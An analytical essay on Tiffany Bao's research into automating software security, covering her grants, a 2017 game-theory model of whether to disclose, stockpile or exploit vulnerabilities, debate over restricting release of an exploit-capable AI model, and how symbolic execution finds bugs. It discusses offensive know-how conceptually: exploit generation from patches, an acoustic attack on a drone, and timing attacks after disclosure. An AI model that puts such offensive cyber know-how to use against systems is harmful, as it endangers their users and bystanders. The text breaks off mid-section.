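# Tiffany Bao on cyber autonomy and the division of security work between people and AI

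## Bao's programme in her interviews and grants

Tiffany Bao is a computer scientist at Arizona State University (ASU). She works on cyber autonomy, her name for automating security work, including deciding what to do with each flaw a machine finds. According to her ASU profile, *Tiffany Bao*, she is an associate professor and associate director of research acceleration at the Center for Cybersecurity and Trusted Foundations. She took her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Her research is divided between analysing programs in the compiled form that computers run and using game theory to choose among responses to a flaw.

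A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something it should not. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. One way to find vulnerabilities is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. Another is symbolic execution, which means running the program on unknowns instead of concrete inputs, then solving for the inputs that reach a given point. People searching for vulnerabilities often have no source code and must first work out what the program does, which is called reverse engineering. A cyber reasoning system finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human intervention. Most of this work is dual use, meaning that it serves attackers as well as defenders, because whoever finds a vulnerability can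 patch it or exploit it.

### The 2016 contest and the missing strategy

The first open competition between cyber reasoning systems was the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. More than 100 teams had entered, and seven machines reached the final. According to DARPA's *CGC*, the machines had to find flaws in custom software that nobody had analysed before, on a network with no outside connection. The organisers scored each machine on how well it protected its hosts, found vulnerabilities across the network and kept its software working, so a clumsy patch could lose points. The final took 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, according to the log at Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. A machine named Mayhem won the $2 million first prize for ForAllSecure,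 a Carnegie Mellon spin-off led by David Brumley, who was Bao's doctoral supervisor.

Mike Walker, who ran the contest, claimed only "proof of principle" for defence at machine speed in DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). The machines could do the whole job unaided, but on software that DARPA had commissioned for them. Mayhem was then invited to play against the best human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference, and Walker told DARPA (2016) that any finish but last place would be shocking.

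Bao thought something else was missing. In an interview just after she defended her thesis, which Tkacik (2018) wrote up for Carnegie Mellon in *Overcoming the Human Bottleneck with Autonomy*, she said that finding and patching bugs were automatic, but "we don't have automatic strategy yet". The machines in Las Vegas patched what they found. An organisation with a real vulnerability has other choices. It can report the flaw to the vendor, or it can write its own patch and consider how robust that patch is.

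Bao used reporting to show why the choice is hard, since even this seemingly safe option can put users at risk. If the vendor releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then target anyone who has not installed it. The right response therefore differs from one vulnerability to the next and depends partly on how criminal hackers behave and what they want, which Bao said she hoped to understand better.

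She used this to argue for autonomy. Every year there are more programs, with more code and so more vulnerabilities. If people have to work out a separate strategy for each vulnerability, they will hold everything up, a problem she called the "human bottleneck". She proposed software that examines your computer, finds the weak points and decides what to do about them, and she compared it to a bodyguard.

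The factual part of the argument has held up. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, reports that by October 2025 AI agents had discovered, validated and patched real vulnerabilities without human intervention. It also reports that the number of records in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, more than doubled in 2026, with a growing share in the two most severe classes. The review does not link these findings, and it would be rash to credit the whole rise to AI, but there are more vulnerabilities to deal with either way. Bao already counted finding and patching as automatic in 2018. Deciding whether to patch, report or wait is a separate ability, and the need for it grows more urgent as finding and patching improve.

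The step from a human bottleneck to full autonomy is weaker. A machine can ease the bottleneck while people still make the decisions, for example by sorting vulnerabilities by urgency or recommending a response for a person to approve. Bao said nothing in 2018 that rules this out. When she and her co-authors won a National Security Agency prize for their game-theoretical model, ASU News' *Changing the game* (2019) described the model's strategies as an aid to both humans and computers. In the same article, Bao said that a security technique has practical merit only to the extent that it helps achieve a security goal. By that standard, full autonomy has to work better than a person with good tools, and she did not compare the two in the 2018 interview.

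### Experts as teachers, developers as users

By 2025 her emphasis had moved. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had given her a CAREER award, its grant for promising early-career researchers, to build SE-bot, a program that steers symbolic execution as an expert would. In ASU News' *Researcher creates AI-powered tools to outsmart hackers*, she compared a program to a maze in which symbolic execution tries every path to find the one that leads to a trap. Real programs have too many paths to try them all. Experts know where to look first, and Bao wants computers to develop something like that intuition.

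The reason she gives is a shortage of experts. ASU News reported nearly 750,000 open cybersecurity jobs in the United States and 3.5 million worldwide. It paraphrased Bao as saying that, while the shortage lasts, the answer is to teach computers to think like people rather than hire more people. The wording is the reporter's, and it sounds more dismissive of hiring than Bao's conduct suggests, since she trains students for these jobs and helps lead Shellphish, the hacking team whose machine came third in 2016.

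The job figures also support the argument only weakly. They count vacancies of every kind, and a firm that needs someone to watch its network has little use for a specialist in symbolic execution. Bao's better argument, which she makes in passing, is that people must understand systems deeply before they can protect them, and that many students lose confidence while learning. If she is right, the kind of experts SE-bot is meant to imitate will stay scarce however many jobs employers advertise.

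"We're not trying to replace people," Bao said. The aim was to give them better tools, so that they could do their jobs without a doctorate in cybersecurity. This seems to conflict with the view seven years earlier, in 2018, that people slowed the system down.

Bao's positions are consistent, and she has probably not changed her mind, because she was talking about different people doing different work. In the 2018 interview, she wants to automate the decision a person makes about what happens to a vulnerability after a machine has found it. In 2025 she was concerned with the search itself, where SE-bot learns from expert analysts' choices and ordinary software developers use the finished tool. Her technical work also shows this interest in users. She co-authored *SoK*, a 2026 review of symbolic execution by Mattei, Lin and colleagues, which applies its findings to the design of usable tools.

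Some tension remains, because a tool that lets a developer manage without a specialist helps the developer but also substitutes for the specialist. Bao hopes for a machine that can match the experts' sense of where to look, "one day perhaps even better". The public summary of the NSF award, which FindGrants reproduces, is blunter than the interview. It describes symbolic execution as cumbersome and error-prone because it needs so much expert intervention, and SE-bot is meant to automate detection work that human experts have traditionally done. This applies the bottleneck argument to search instead of strategy.

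"Not trying to replace people" is therefore safest when read as a claim about jobs under present conditions. While so many jobs are unfilled, a machine can take over an expert's task without putting anyone out of work. If SE-bot or its successors become as good as Bao hopes, the shortage may end, which would remove the reason for thinking that the machine only fills a gap. She did not say in the interview what she would want in that case.

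### What the grants pay for

The table sets out her projects, with dates and roles mainly from the listings of ASU and the Arizona Board of Regents.

| Project | Funder and dates | Bao's role | Part of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-bot (CAREER award) | NSF, 2025 to July 2030 | Leads | Search, with experts as teachers |
| Symbolizing Viability | NSF, May 2023 to April 2027 | Leads | Search: practical symbolic execution |
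| SENPAI | DARPA, January 2024 to August 2027 | Leads | Finding, exploiting and patching in physical equipment |
| RxCRS | Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, September 2023 to September 2025 | Co-investigator | Finding and patching in health care |
| Machine-learning platform for vulnerability analysis and reverse engineering | Army Research Office, February 2023 to July 2024 | Co-investigator | Search |
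| SaltCircle | DARPA, January to October 2023 | Co-investigator | No public description |
| Assessing Cyber Training by Cyber Operation Mistakes | Office of Naval Research, July 2023 to June 2026 | Not specified | Training people |
| American Cybersecurity Education Institute | DARPA, April 2024 to April 2026 | Co-investigator | Training people |
| Personalised cyber deception | Department of Defense, three years from 2024 | Works with the lead, Rakibul Hasan | Understanding attackers |

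The two NSF grants pay for the search. FindGrants lists up to $292,000 for SE-bot. Arizona Board of Regents' *SaTC* lists $1,199,992 for the older grant, which Bao leads with her colleague Yan Shoshitaishvili. The older grant's subtitle describes its aim as paving the road to practical symbolic execution, which implies that the method is not yet practical enough.

SENPAI is a much bigger project, with $15 million from DARPA, of which $8 million goes directly to Bao's team, according to ASU News' *ASU team creates fast tools to secure cyberphysical systems*. It deals with cyber-physical systems, in which hardware and software together control equipment such as a drone, a satellite or a self-driving car. Bao said experts can already do much of the work of finding and patching vulnerabilities in these systems, but it takes them months or years. She wants the whole process to take no more than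 a month. In one scenario the team considered, an attacker takes over a drone's camera to crash the drone. The analyst then needs to know which bugs the camera's software might contain, how false images would alter the flight, and what would protect the whole machine. People are a bottleneck in this work because reverse engineering is slow, but they are also the intended users of SENPAI, which Bao describes as a set of tools for security experts.

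The project belongs to a DARPA programme called FIRE. DARPA's *FIRE* gives the full name as Faithful Integrated Reverse-engineering and Exploitation, and the agency wants tools that "find, exploit, and patch" vulnerabilities. ASU News gave the last word of the name as "Emulation", which obscures the programme's potential use for attack as well as defence. The Debrief's *Pentagon Launches Classified Program To Reverse-Engineer and Exploit Emerging Tech*, based on DARPA's presentation and tender documents of March 2023, reported a target of finishing within a month of receiving the hardware. It also judged that FIRE could give the Pentagon new ways to attack enemy systems as well as secure its own. DARPA's demonstration used a small drone that falls out of the air when sound of a certain frequency feeds false readings to its gyroscope. Someone who discovers this weakness could shield the gyroscope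 or use sound to attack the drone. Bao's public remarks are about protection, particularly of ageing equipment designed without security in mind. The Debrief's assessment concerns the programme as a whole and is not evidence of what her team builds.

A smaller mismatch concerns method. Sandeep Gupta, who handles the physical side of SENPAI, said the team would essentially make a digital twin, a virtual copy of something like a drone. DARPA considers digital twins too slow and complex for the purpose and set up FIRE to show that models with just enough fidelity will work. Gupta may be using the term more loosely than DARPA does.

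RxCRS, which Fish Wang leads with Bao as one of seven co-investigators, applies the cyber reasoning system to hospitals. ARPA-H, the funder, aims to cut the effort and cost of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in legacy medical devices, according to its *RxCRS*. *Assessing critical vulnerabilities in health care software* puts the award at $10 million and says the work is needed because much of the industry runs on outdated code with known vulnerabilities and no patches. This complicates the choice Bao described in 2018. Reporting a flaw does little good where no patch will follow, so a machine that writes patches gives the defender a new option.

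Other grants go towards training people. The education institute has $4.5 million to develop standards and curricula in response to the staff shortage, Newswise reported. Only the Navy project's title, funder and dates are public; the title suggests that its researchers judge training by the mistakes operators make. Bao shares this work with colleagues, so it is weak evidence of her own priorities, but a group that expected to do without human specialists soon would probably not invest in it.

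The deception project follows up on her remark about criminal hackers. The ASU News article *ASU receives 3 awards for research critical to national security* (2024) describes a study, worth up to $600,000, of how attackers' traits, such as tolerance of ambiguity or decision-making under pressure, affect the attacks they choose. Hasan wants to use the results to build honeypots (decoy servers or files) that suit the individual attacker.

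In 2018, Bao found that a way to choose automatically among responses to a vulnerability was missing. No project in the table has this as its stated purpose, and the visible funding is for finding and patching vulnerabilities. Bao still works on related problems, and ASU's list of her publications includes a 2025 paper on how to allocate a defender's resources.

### AI risk and regulation

In her interviews, Bao does not discuss whether governments should regulate AI models, catastrophic risk from AI, or who is responsible when an autonomous system handles a vulnerability badly. The stories listed in *Tiffany Bao*, ASU's index of its coverage of her, are about research, rankings and awards. Secrecy may explain part of this gap, since The Debrief expected most of FIRE to stay classified. Her colleague Nadya Bliss has been more forthcoming. According to ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem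 — and also a solution* (2026), Bliss co-wrote an expert report concluding that AI helps both attackers and defenders and that attackers seem to be ahead for now. Bao may or may not share this view.

Bao came closest to policy in a 2025 interview, when she said that companies underinvest in security because it only helps them avoid losses. She used this to argue for university research, rather than regulation or legal liability, because universities can take risks that firms will not.

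She also defended the plan to release SE-bot as open source, saying that sharing saves time, builds trust and helps everyone move faster. That includes attackers, and Bao herself argued in 2018 that releasing a patch can arm them, but she did not apply this point to her own tools in either interview. She could reply that developers can run SE-bot on their code before they ship it, while attackers have to wait until afterwards. That defence would be reasonable for new software but weak for the old drones and medical devices that her other projects are meant to protect.

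## Game theory: deciding what to do with a discovered vulnerability

Bao had worked on the missing strategy before she described the gap in her 2018 interview. As a doctoral student, she used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In *How Shall We Play a Game?*, Bao, Shoshitaishvili and four colleagues (2017) ask what a state should do with a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no patch because whoever found it has not disclosed it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had recently said that it disclosed 91% of the zero-days it discovered, after its analysts weighed each case by hand.

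### The 2017 game

The game has two players, each with vulnerable computers and the means to attack the other's. In each round, a player who knows of the vulnerability can attack, release a patch, or stockpile the vulnerability for later, while a player who does not know of it can only wait. Bao and colleagues treat disclosing and patching as a single action because a disclosure usually comes with a fix. They also assume that anyone who knows of the vulnerability has an exploit for it.

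Five quantities describe each player:

- p, the chance of discovering the vulnerability in a given round
- q, the chance of capturing the exploit when attacked and using it against others
- u, the gain from attacking in a given round
- δ, the number of rounds needed to build an exploit by studying the other side's patch
- h, the progress of patching on the player's own machines

Both players know all of these values. Bao has also published research on reusing captured exploits, which supports the assumption that players can do so.

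Each player sees only released patches and the attacks it detects, so it must estimate the probability, b, that the other already knows about the vulnerability. After a round without an attack, b rises to 1 − (1 − b)(1 − p), where p is the other player's chance of discovering the vulnerability in that round. If p is 10% and b starts at zero, b is 10% after one round, 19% after two and 27% after three. Attacking raises b faster, to 1 − (1 − b)(1 − p)(1 − q), where q is the chance that the victim captures the exploit.

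The payoffs are zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Before a patch exists, a player who attacks gains u, while stockpiling gains nothing in itself. After the patch, a player who attacks gains only to the extent that the victim's machines are still unpatched.

Games with hidden information are hard to solve because each player must reason about what the other believes, what the other believes about its beliefs, and so on without end. If the players' abilities are public, each player can calculate the other's beliefs, and the algorithm can treat those beliefs as part of the state of the game. The algorithm works back from a chosen final round. In every state, it picks the action that leaves player 1 best off after player 2's most damaging reply, counting the current payoff and the expected value of later rounds. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies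 in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The problem becomes easier after one player discloses the vulnerability, because the other then reveals nothing by attacking. Bao and her coauthors prove that the other player should attack as soon as it has an exploit.

The mathematics for the stage before disclosure has a gap. The algorithm considers only definite actions, not random mixtures of them, and some games in which both sides move at once, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium of that kind. The paper does not prove that this game always has one, and where it does not, the computed strategy is only the cautious choice for player 1. The printed payoff table also appears to contain an error, because it multiplies an attacker's gain by the share of machines already patched when the argument needs the share still exposed. The paper includes pseudo-code but not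 the program itself, so readers cannot tell from it whether the error affected the results.

### When disclosure comes before an attack

Moore, Friedman and Procaccia (2010), in *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, had already modelled players who both attack and defend, because the United States was making one military command responsible for both. In their game, as Bao and colleagues describe it, each player chooses once between attacking and disclosing the vulnerability, and at least one player always attacks. A later model by Schramm and others dealt with timing and implied that an attacker should not wait. It assumed that each side knew whether the other had found the vulnerability and how long ago.

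The best strategy changes when players can make several moves. In one worked game, both players have a 50% chance of discovering the vulnerability in each round, but player 2 gains 20 from an attack and player 1 gains only 1. Player 2 is better at reusing captured exploits (90% versus 20%), while player 1 patches faster. Player 1's best strategy is to disclose immediately and attack two rounds later, while some of player 2's machines are still exposed.

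This result weakens the case for treating a high disclosure rate as a sign of restraint. Bao and colleagues point out that the NSA's 91% disclosure rate leaves open whether the agency used those vulnerabilities, either before or after disclosing them.

In a second game, both players disclose and neither attacks, contrary to the 2010 result. Player 1 has an 80% chance of finding the vulnerability each round, and player 2 has a 1% chance. Player 1 still doesn't attack, because player 2 would probably capture the exploit and do more damage with it. It doesn't stockpile because player 2 might find the vulnerability independently. This outcome depends on both the risk of exploit reuse and fast patching. If exploits can't be reused, both players attack until the end. If player 2 takes 20 rounds to patch instead of 10, player 1 attacks.

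Bao and her coauthors then replayed the Cyber Grand Challenge as Shellphish, whose machine had attacked and patched as soon as it could. They estimated the parameters from the first 15 rounds and applied their strategy to the rest. The score rose from 254,452 to 268,543, or about 5.5%. That would have moved Shellphish from third place to second and won it another $250,000. In a separate test on the closing rounds, the score improved on 5 of 11 programs and fell on none.

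This evidence is encouraging but limited. The replay kept the other teams' actions fixed, although real opponents would have adapted. The contest was not zero-sum, so the authors had to compute the equilibrium one round at a time. The modified machine also withdrew some patches once it had information about how many points it lost by using them. That is sensible in a contest, but it is a different decision from whether to tell a vendor about a flaw.

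The 2017 paper presents the method as a way to augment human decisions. The program solves games of up to 50 rounds within seconds and returns a plan, such as patching and then attacking two rounds later, which an official could accept or reject. A poster of the same title by Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues makes the strategy generator a key component of a fully autonomous system. Bao models every party as an algorithm in her thesis, *Autonomous Computer Security Game* (2018). The same calculation could assist people or guide an autonomous system, but for now the case for assistance looks stronger, because changing one parameter can change the recommendation from disclosing to attacking.

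### Why each vulnerability needs its own strategy

Bao warned in 2018 that attackers can work back from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Bao and colleagues cite earlier work by Brumley and others in which a program generated exploits from patches, at least in some cases. Patching a single computer may take minutes, but a large organisation can need days or months to patch all its machines.

The danger of that delay depends on the vulnerability. A browser that updates itself overnight leaves attackers little time, whereas a hospital device that nobody updates may stay exposed for years. The danger also depends on who else is likely to know about the flaw already.

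An example much simpler than the paper's model shows how the risk of rediscovery affects the choice. Suppose that holding a vulnerability gains 10 if the rival does not find it and loses 30 if the rival does, while disclosing it gains 0. If r is the chance that the rival finds it, the expected value of holding is 10(1 − r) − 30r, or 10 − 40r. Holding is therefore better than disclosing only when r is below 25%. Its expected value is 6 when r is 10% and −6 when r is 40%.

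AI makes rediscovery more likely. If the rival has a 5% chance of finding the vulnerability each month, its chance of having found it is 23% after five months and 26% after six, so a state can hold the vulnerability for five months before the risk outweighs the benefit. If better AI doubles the monthly chance to 10%, the limit falls to two months.

But AI can also make disclosure less attractive. Burt (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours*, reported on how quickly a new model could produce exploits for known vulnerabilities. Suppose such exploits reduce the discloser's payoff by 4 before everyone has installed the patch. Holding is then the better choice up to a rediscovery chance of 35%, rather than 25%. Faster patching reduces that loss and makes disclosure attractive again.

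The illustration omits the option of attacking at once, before the rival finds the vulnerability. In the paper's second game, only the risk of the exploit being captured ruled that out. A state that expects the vulnerability to stay secret only briefly may use it rather than disclose it.

### Whose losses count

Bao and colleagues chose the payoffs in the worked games themselves, and the payoffs in the contest came from a scoreboard, which real conflicts don't have. They suggest estimating discovery rates from how often researchers independently find the same vulnerability, but they propose no comparable way to measure what an attack is worth. They leave the question of how robust the strategies are to parameter errors for later work.

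They also acknowledge the limits of their assumptions about behaviour. The model assumes that players are rational, but governments sometimes act irrationally. It also treats each player's abilities as public knowledge, so a state could mislead a rival by never attacking and appearing weak. Players in the model learn nothing from the absence of attacks, although a player who detects every attack and sees none has good reason to think that an aggressive rival lacks the exploit. The model also sets no limit on staff, so a player can write an exploit and a patch at the same time.

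The zero-sum payoffs are a more serious problem. When a state keeps a vulnerability in widely used software, it leaves its own citizens exposed, along with people in countries that have no part in the conflict. A zero-sum game includes only what one player loses to the other, so it omits the harm to these people. Suppose that rediscovery in the illustration causes a loss of 30 for the state and another 60 for bystanders. The state would still hold the vulnerability up to a 25% chance of rediscovery, but counting all the harm would lower that limit to 10%. At 20%, a perfect algorithm working for the state would recommend holding the vulnerability, even though bystanders would bear most of the risk.

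A better algorithm cannot fix this, because somebody has to decide whose losses to count. In *Cyber Autonomy in Software Security*, Shoshitaishvili and Bao (2021) repeat her view that techniques are useful only so far as they help achieve a goal, whether that of an individual, a company or a nation. These goals will often conflict. A machine can reasonably calculate the best response to a given set of payoffs, but the people who set the payoffs should be accountable for them.

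### Allocating the defenders' time

Bao's later work in game theory deals with a more ordinary problem: the defender wants to fix every vulnerability but lacks the staff. *Teamwork Makes the Defense Work* (Liu, Bazzi and colleagues, 2025), which Bao co-wrote, models this as a game in which the defender never attacks and the payoffs need not be zero-sum.

The defender commits to a plan that gives each vulnerability some probability of protection. An attacker who knows those probabilities then picks the most rewarding target. To protect a vulnerability, an analyst first traces the report to a component, then a developer writes a patch with the analyst's guidance, and then others test and release it. The vulnerability counts as unprotected until every step is finished, and each employee has limited hours.

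The SWING algorithm searches for the lowest payoff to which the defender can limit the attacker. It tries the midpoint of the possible range, calculates how much protection that limit requires, and checks whether the staff have enough hours to provide it. If they do, it tries a lower value, and if not, a higher one.

Liu and colleagues tested SWING on 20 weeks of work at an unnamed Fortune 500 technology company, where 38 employees received about 50 urgent reports a week and chose among them partly at random. They report that SWING raised the average detection rate for high-risk vulnerabilities from 10% to 90.91%. This rate probably reflects how often the plan protects the target that a well-informed attacker would choose, not how many vulnerabilities get fixed, because the same 38 people could hardly fix nine times as many by reordering their work. It comes from a calculation rather than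 from observed attacks.

In simulations on the same data, making employees a given percentage more efficient helped more than increasing their number by that percentage, which is relevant to Bao's wish to give people better tools. The division of labour is clearer than in the 2017 paper, with SWING choosing which reports people work on.

### Open and restricted release

SWING's code is public, and an attacker gains little from a program that schedules repairs. Deciding whether to release code is harder for tools that find vulnerabilities or write exploits. Bao plans to release SE-bot as open source. On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic instead limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Bao made her case for sharing in 2025, about a much narrower tool, so it should not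 be read as a view on Anthropic's decision.

The stakes depended on what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence that June and considered exploit writing separately from discovery. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

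The gain in discovery was less clear. Across 21 organisations, records of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million in model credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one vulnerability, which was of low severity.

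Restriction makes the most sense for exploit writing, though defenders need the skill too. A working exploit proves that a suspected vulnerability is real, and Epoch AI thinks this partly explains the model's low rate of false alarms. Epoch AI also reports that two of Anthropic's partners saw the model chain minor vulnerabilities into serious exploits. This is a problem for the 2017 game because it treats each vulnerability as a separate contest.

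The main argument for restricting release is that it gives defenders time. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation that Giovanni Vigna, a co-author of the 2017 game, helped to write, explains why attackers are likely to benefit from AI first. AI can reduce the steps needed to find vulnerabilities and write exploits, but defenders still have to coordinate teams and deploy patches without breaking anything. Early access lets defenders start before attackers have the same tool. Those with early access had many vulnerabilities to fix. Cimpanu (2026), in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, relayed Anthropic's figure of more than 23,000 in over 1,000 open-source projects after six weeks. A company can also widen a restricted release later, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

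However, an access programme reaches a limited number of organisations, while vulnerable software is widespread. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it unaided. Still, if AISLE is right, determined attackers already have much of the ability to discover vulnerabilities, and restriction mostly deprives defenders outside the programme. Restriction also makes the developer's claims harder to check, as a critic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained. Bao's point that sharing builds trust applies here, since outsiders can examine an open tool.

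The National Academies consultation makes no formal recommendations, but its analysis supports controlled access only as a temporary measure that may gain time but is unlikely to last as capable open models spread. Nadya Bliss, another of its authors, told ASU News that limiting release was not enough and that building resilient systems mattered much more.

The choice of policy should depend on whether a tool does more to speed up exploits or to get patches installed. Releasing an SE-bot openly could be justified if developers use it before they ship their software. Mythos Preview was a good candidate for a delay, because its clearest advance was in writing exploits and many of the vulnerabilities it had found still needed patches. The delay could not be long, because on Epoch AI's central estimate, the earlier trend would have reached the model's April level by about November 2026. Any of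 those vulnerabilities still unpatched by then would have been exposed to attackers with comparable tools.

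## Program-analysis studies: teaching a machine to search as experts do

Bao's plan for SE-bot assumes that symbolic execution works much better when an expert guides it, and that a machine can learn to guide it.

### From foobar to a billion paths

*A Modularized Framework for Symbolic Execution and Application for Usable Tool Design* (Mattei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the review Bao co-wrote, explains the method with a nine-line function called foobar. The function takes two integers, a and b, and starts with x = 1 and y = 0. If a is not 0, it sets y to 3 + x, which is 4, and then, if b is 0, it sets x to 2(a + b). Finally, it compares x and y, and the program fails if they are equal.

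A symbolic execution engine treats a and b as unknowns. At the first branch, it uses a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, to check whether a can be 0 and whether it can be anything else. Both are possible, so the engine splits the run in two and records the condition for each. The inner branch splits one of these runs again, which makes three paths.

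| Condition on the path | x | y | x − y | Can the check fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0 | 1 | 4 | −3 | No |
| a ≠ 0 and b = 0 | 2a | 4 | 2a − 4 | Yes, when a = 2 |

For the last path, the solver returns a = 2, b = 0, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the function on those values. A fuzzer choosing both numbers at random would have to find this pair among roughly 18 quintillion.

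Foobar has only three paths because one branch sits inside the other. Bailey and Nicholas (2025) explain in *Symbolic Execution in Practice* that independent branches each double the number of paths, so n branches give up to 2ⁿ paths. Ten branches give 1,024, 20 give about a million and 30 give about 1.07 billion. At 1,000 paths a second, an engine would need 12 days for 30 branches and 35 years for 40. This growth is called path explosion, and it happens in ordinary code. File parsers and device drivers often check one byte of input after another, and a loop whose length depends on the input can add a path with each iteration.

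The method has other limits. Solvers slow down as the number of conditions grows, and they handle some kinds of arithmetic badly. The engine also has to imitate whatever the program interacts with, such as the operating system or a network, and a poor imitation leads to wrong conditions. Sometimes the program doesn't follow the intended path when it runs on the solver's input.

Now suppose ten of the 30 branches only affect how the program prints its output. An analyst who notices this and removes the printing code reduces the number of paths from 1.07 billion to about a million. Bao wants SE-bot to make that kind of judgement.

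### What SE-bot would do

The NSF abstract on FindGrants describes SE-bot, a system that uses machine learning and rules of thumb to detect slowdowns, then eases them. It might put promising paths first (path prioritisation) or analyse only part of the program (partial execution). Eventually, it should also predict and prevent slowdowns. Bao's team plans to study how experts handle these problems and break their strategies into tasks that a machine can learn. SE-bot targets compiled (binary) code, so it should not need the source code.

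Bao is building two versions of the bot. The reactive one responds to trouble as a person would, and the proactive one acts before trouble starts. She compared the first to braking at a red light and the second to predicting that the light is about to change. Each branch can double the number of paths, so by the time a reactive bot detects ten needless branches, they may already have multiplied the paths by 1,024 and filled the computer's memory. But a proactive bot can misjudge code that would have caused no trouble, and it might skip a vulnerability there.

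Bao has collected examples of analysts' work to train both versions, but ASU News gives no figures for them. The set may well be small because such analysts are scarce.

Little has been published from the SE-bot award so far. Mattei and colleagues list the award, number 2442984, among their funders, but they survey the field and do not test the tool. Neither an evaluation of SE-bot nor the promised open-source code appears to be public yet, which is unsurprising this early in a five-year award. For now, the evidence for Bao's assumptions has to come from other work.

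### Two days with an expert

Researchers had long believed that an expert could help a symbolic execution engine when it ran into trouble, but few had measured the effect. In *Evaluating Manual Intervention to Address the Challenges of Bug Finding with KLEE*, Galea, Heelan and colleagues (2018) collected 133 real bugs from eight open-source programs. They tested KLEE, a widely used engine, in one-hour runs on 24 versions of these programs, and it found very few of the known bugs. Often a single place in a program caused most of the splitting into separate execution paths.

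They then worked through the programs by hand. After each run, they looked for the place where paths multiplied, changed the program and ran KLEE again. In the network tool tcpdump, formatting and printing caused 61% of the splits, so they replaced the print function with an empty one. In the compression library zlib, a loop that skips a comment caused 42%, so they told KLEE to assume the comment was empty. In libjpeg, every path got stuck filling a fixed table, which took nearly 20 million instructions. They calculated the table in advance, and coverage (the share of the program's instructions that KLEE reached) rose from 13% to 19%.

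Another change required intuition about where bugs lie. Tcpdump reserves memory according to a number in its input file, and KLEE must choose one value for it. KLEE found 4 bugs with a value of 6, 32 with 128, and 3 with 262,144. The researchers restricted the value to between 128 and 256.

Across 18 targets, these changes raised coverage by an average of 3.08 percentage points. KLEE found 61 bugs in the latest version of tcpdump, up from 32. In one version of the web browser w3m, it found 24, up from 4, mainly because the researchers wrote a small program that called the character-conversion code directly, a form of partial execution. But on 10 of the 18 targets, KLEE found no more bugs than before. Each target took about two days, including KLEE's running time.

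So steering helps, but unevenly. Galea and colleagues admit that knowing the bugs in their collection may have influenced their choices. That can't explain the extra bugs found in the latest tcpdump, because those bugs were new.

Their account also suggests that a machine could most easily take over detecting slowdowns, which is fairly mechanical because KLEE records where paths multiply. Knowing that the code there doesn't matter is harder, because it depends on understanding what the code is for. After seven rounds on a program called file, 46% of the splits came from one parsing function that every path had to pass through. The experts could see nothing there to discard, so a machine that imitated them perfectly would get stuck there too.

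### Learning where to look

Bao had already worked on the learning problem in *SyML* (2021), written with Ruaro, Zeng and others. The paper describes a system trained on recorded runs of vulnerable programs. The system extracted features from each run, such as memory accesses, system calls and the complexity of the functions involved. Its models learned what vulnerable paths tend to look like, then ranked the paths in programs outside the training data. Bao and her co-authors tested the system on the Cyber Grand Challenge programs and three real Linux programs. It triggered more vulnerabilities, and different ones, than earlier ways of ranking paths.

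This is good evidence that a machine can learn where to look, although DARPA commissioned the contest programs and three real programs is a small sample. It is weaker evidence for SE-bot's method. The abstract describes SyML as replicating human expertise, but its models learned from vulnerable paths, without any record of experts' choices. If vulnerable paths are enough to teach a machine where to look, Bao may not need the analysts' examples.

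The 2026 review places SE-bot in a crowded field. Mattei and colleagues analysed 225 technical papers from the past 15 years and divided symbolic execution into five modules:

- the execution driver, which runs the program and splits the paths
- the search heuristic, which decides which paths to follow
- the symbolic state manager, which stores what the engine knows about each path
- the environment and memory model, which imitates everything outside the program
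- the constraint solver

They count 85 papers on prioritising paths, including 40 on discarding unpromising paths and 36 on choosing which to follow first. Another ranking method would add little by itself. SE-bot's more distinctive features are the expert data and the attempt to predict slowdowns. It will probably also have to change more than the search heuristic, because no ordering of paths would have fixed tcpdump's memory problem.

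The review's other half covers 66 papers on how developers and security professionals use analysis tools. Mattei and colleagues draw six guidelines from them. A tool should fit into existing work, be easy to start with but allow depth, give informative results, let the user adjust and rerun it quickly, show its output next to the code, and support collaboration. The advice about informative results is the most common, though the printed counts are unreliable, since one table attributes it to 70 papers, more than the 66 covered.

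For symbolic execution, Mattei and colleagues suggest that beginners start with a search heuristic based on machine learning, which experts can override. They also suggest letting users return to an earlier state and choose a different path. SE-bot could supply the default heuristic, but it would then need controls and explanations as well as good predictions. Mattei and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines still need testing with users.

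### Language models in the expert's place

Language models are the strongest challenge to SE-bot because they may be able to do the expert's part without being taught by experts. A model trained on a lot of code may already be able to identify a print function as irrelevant to a memory bug.

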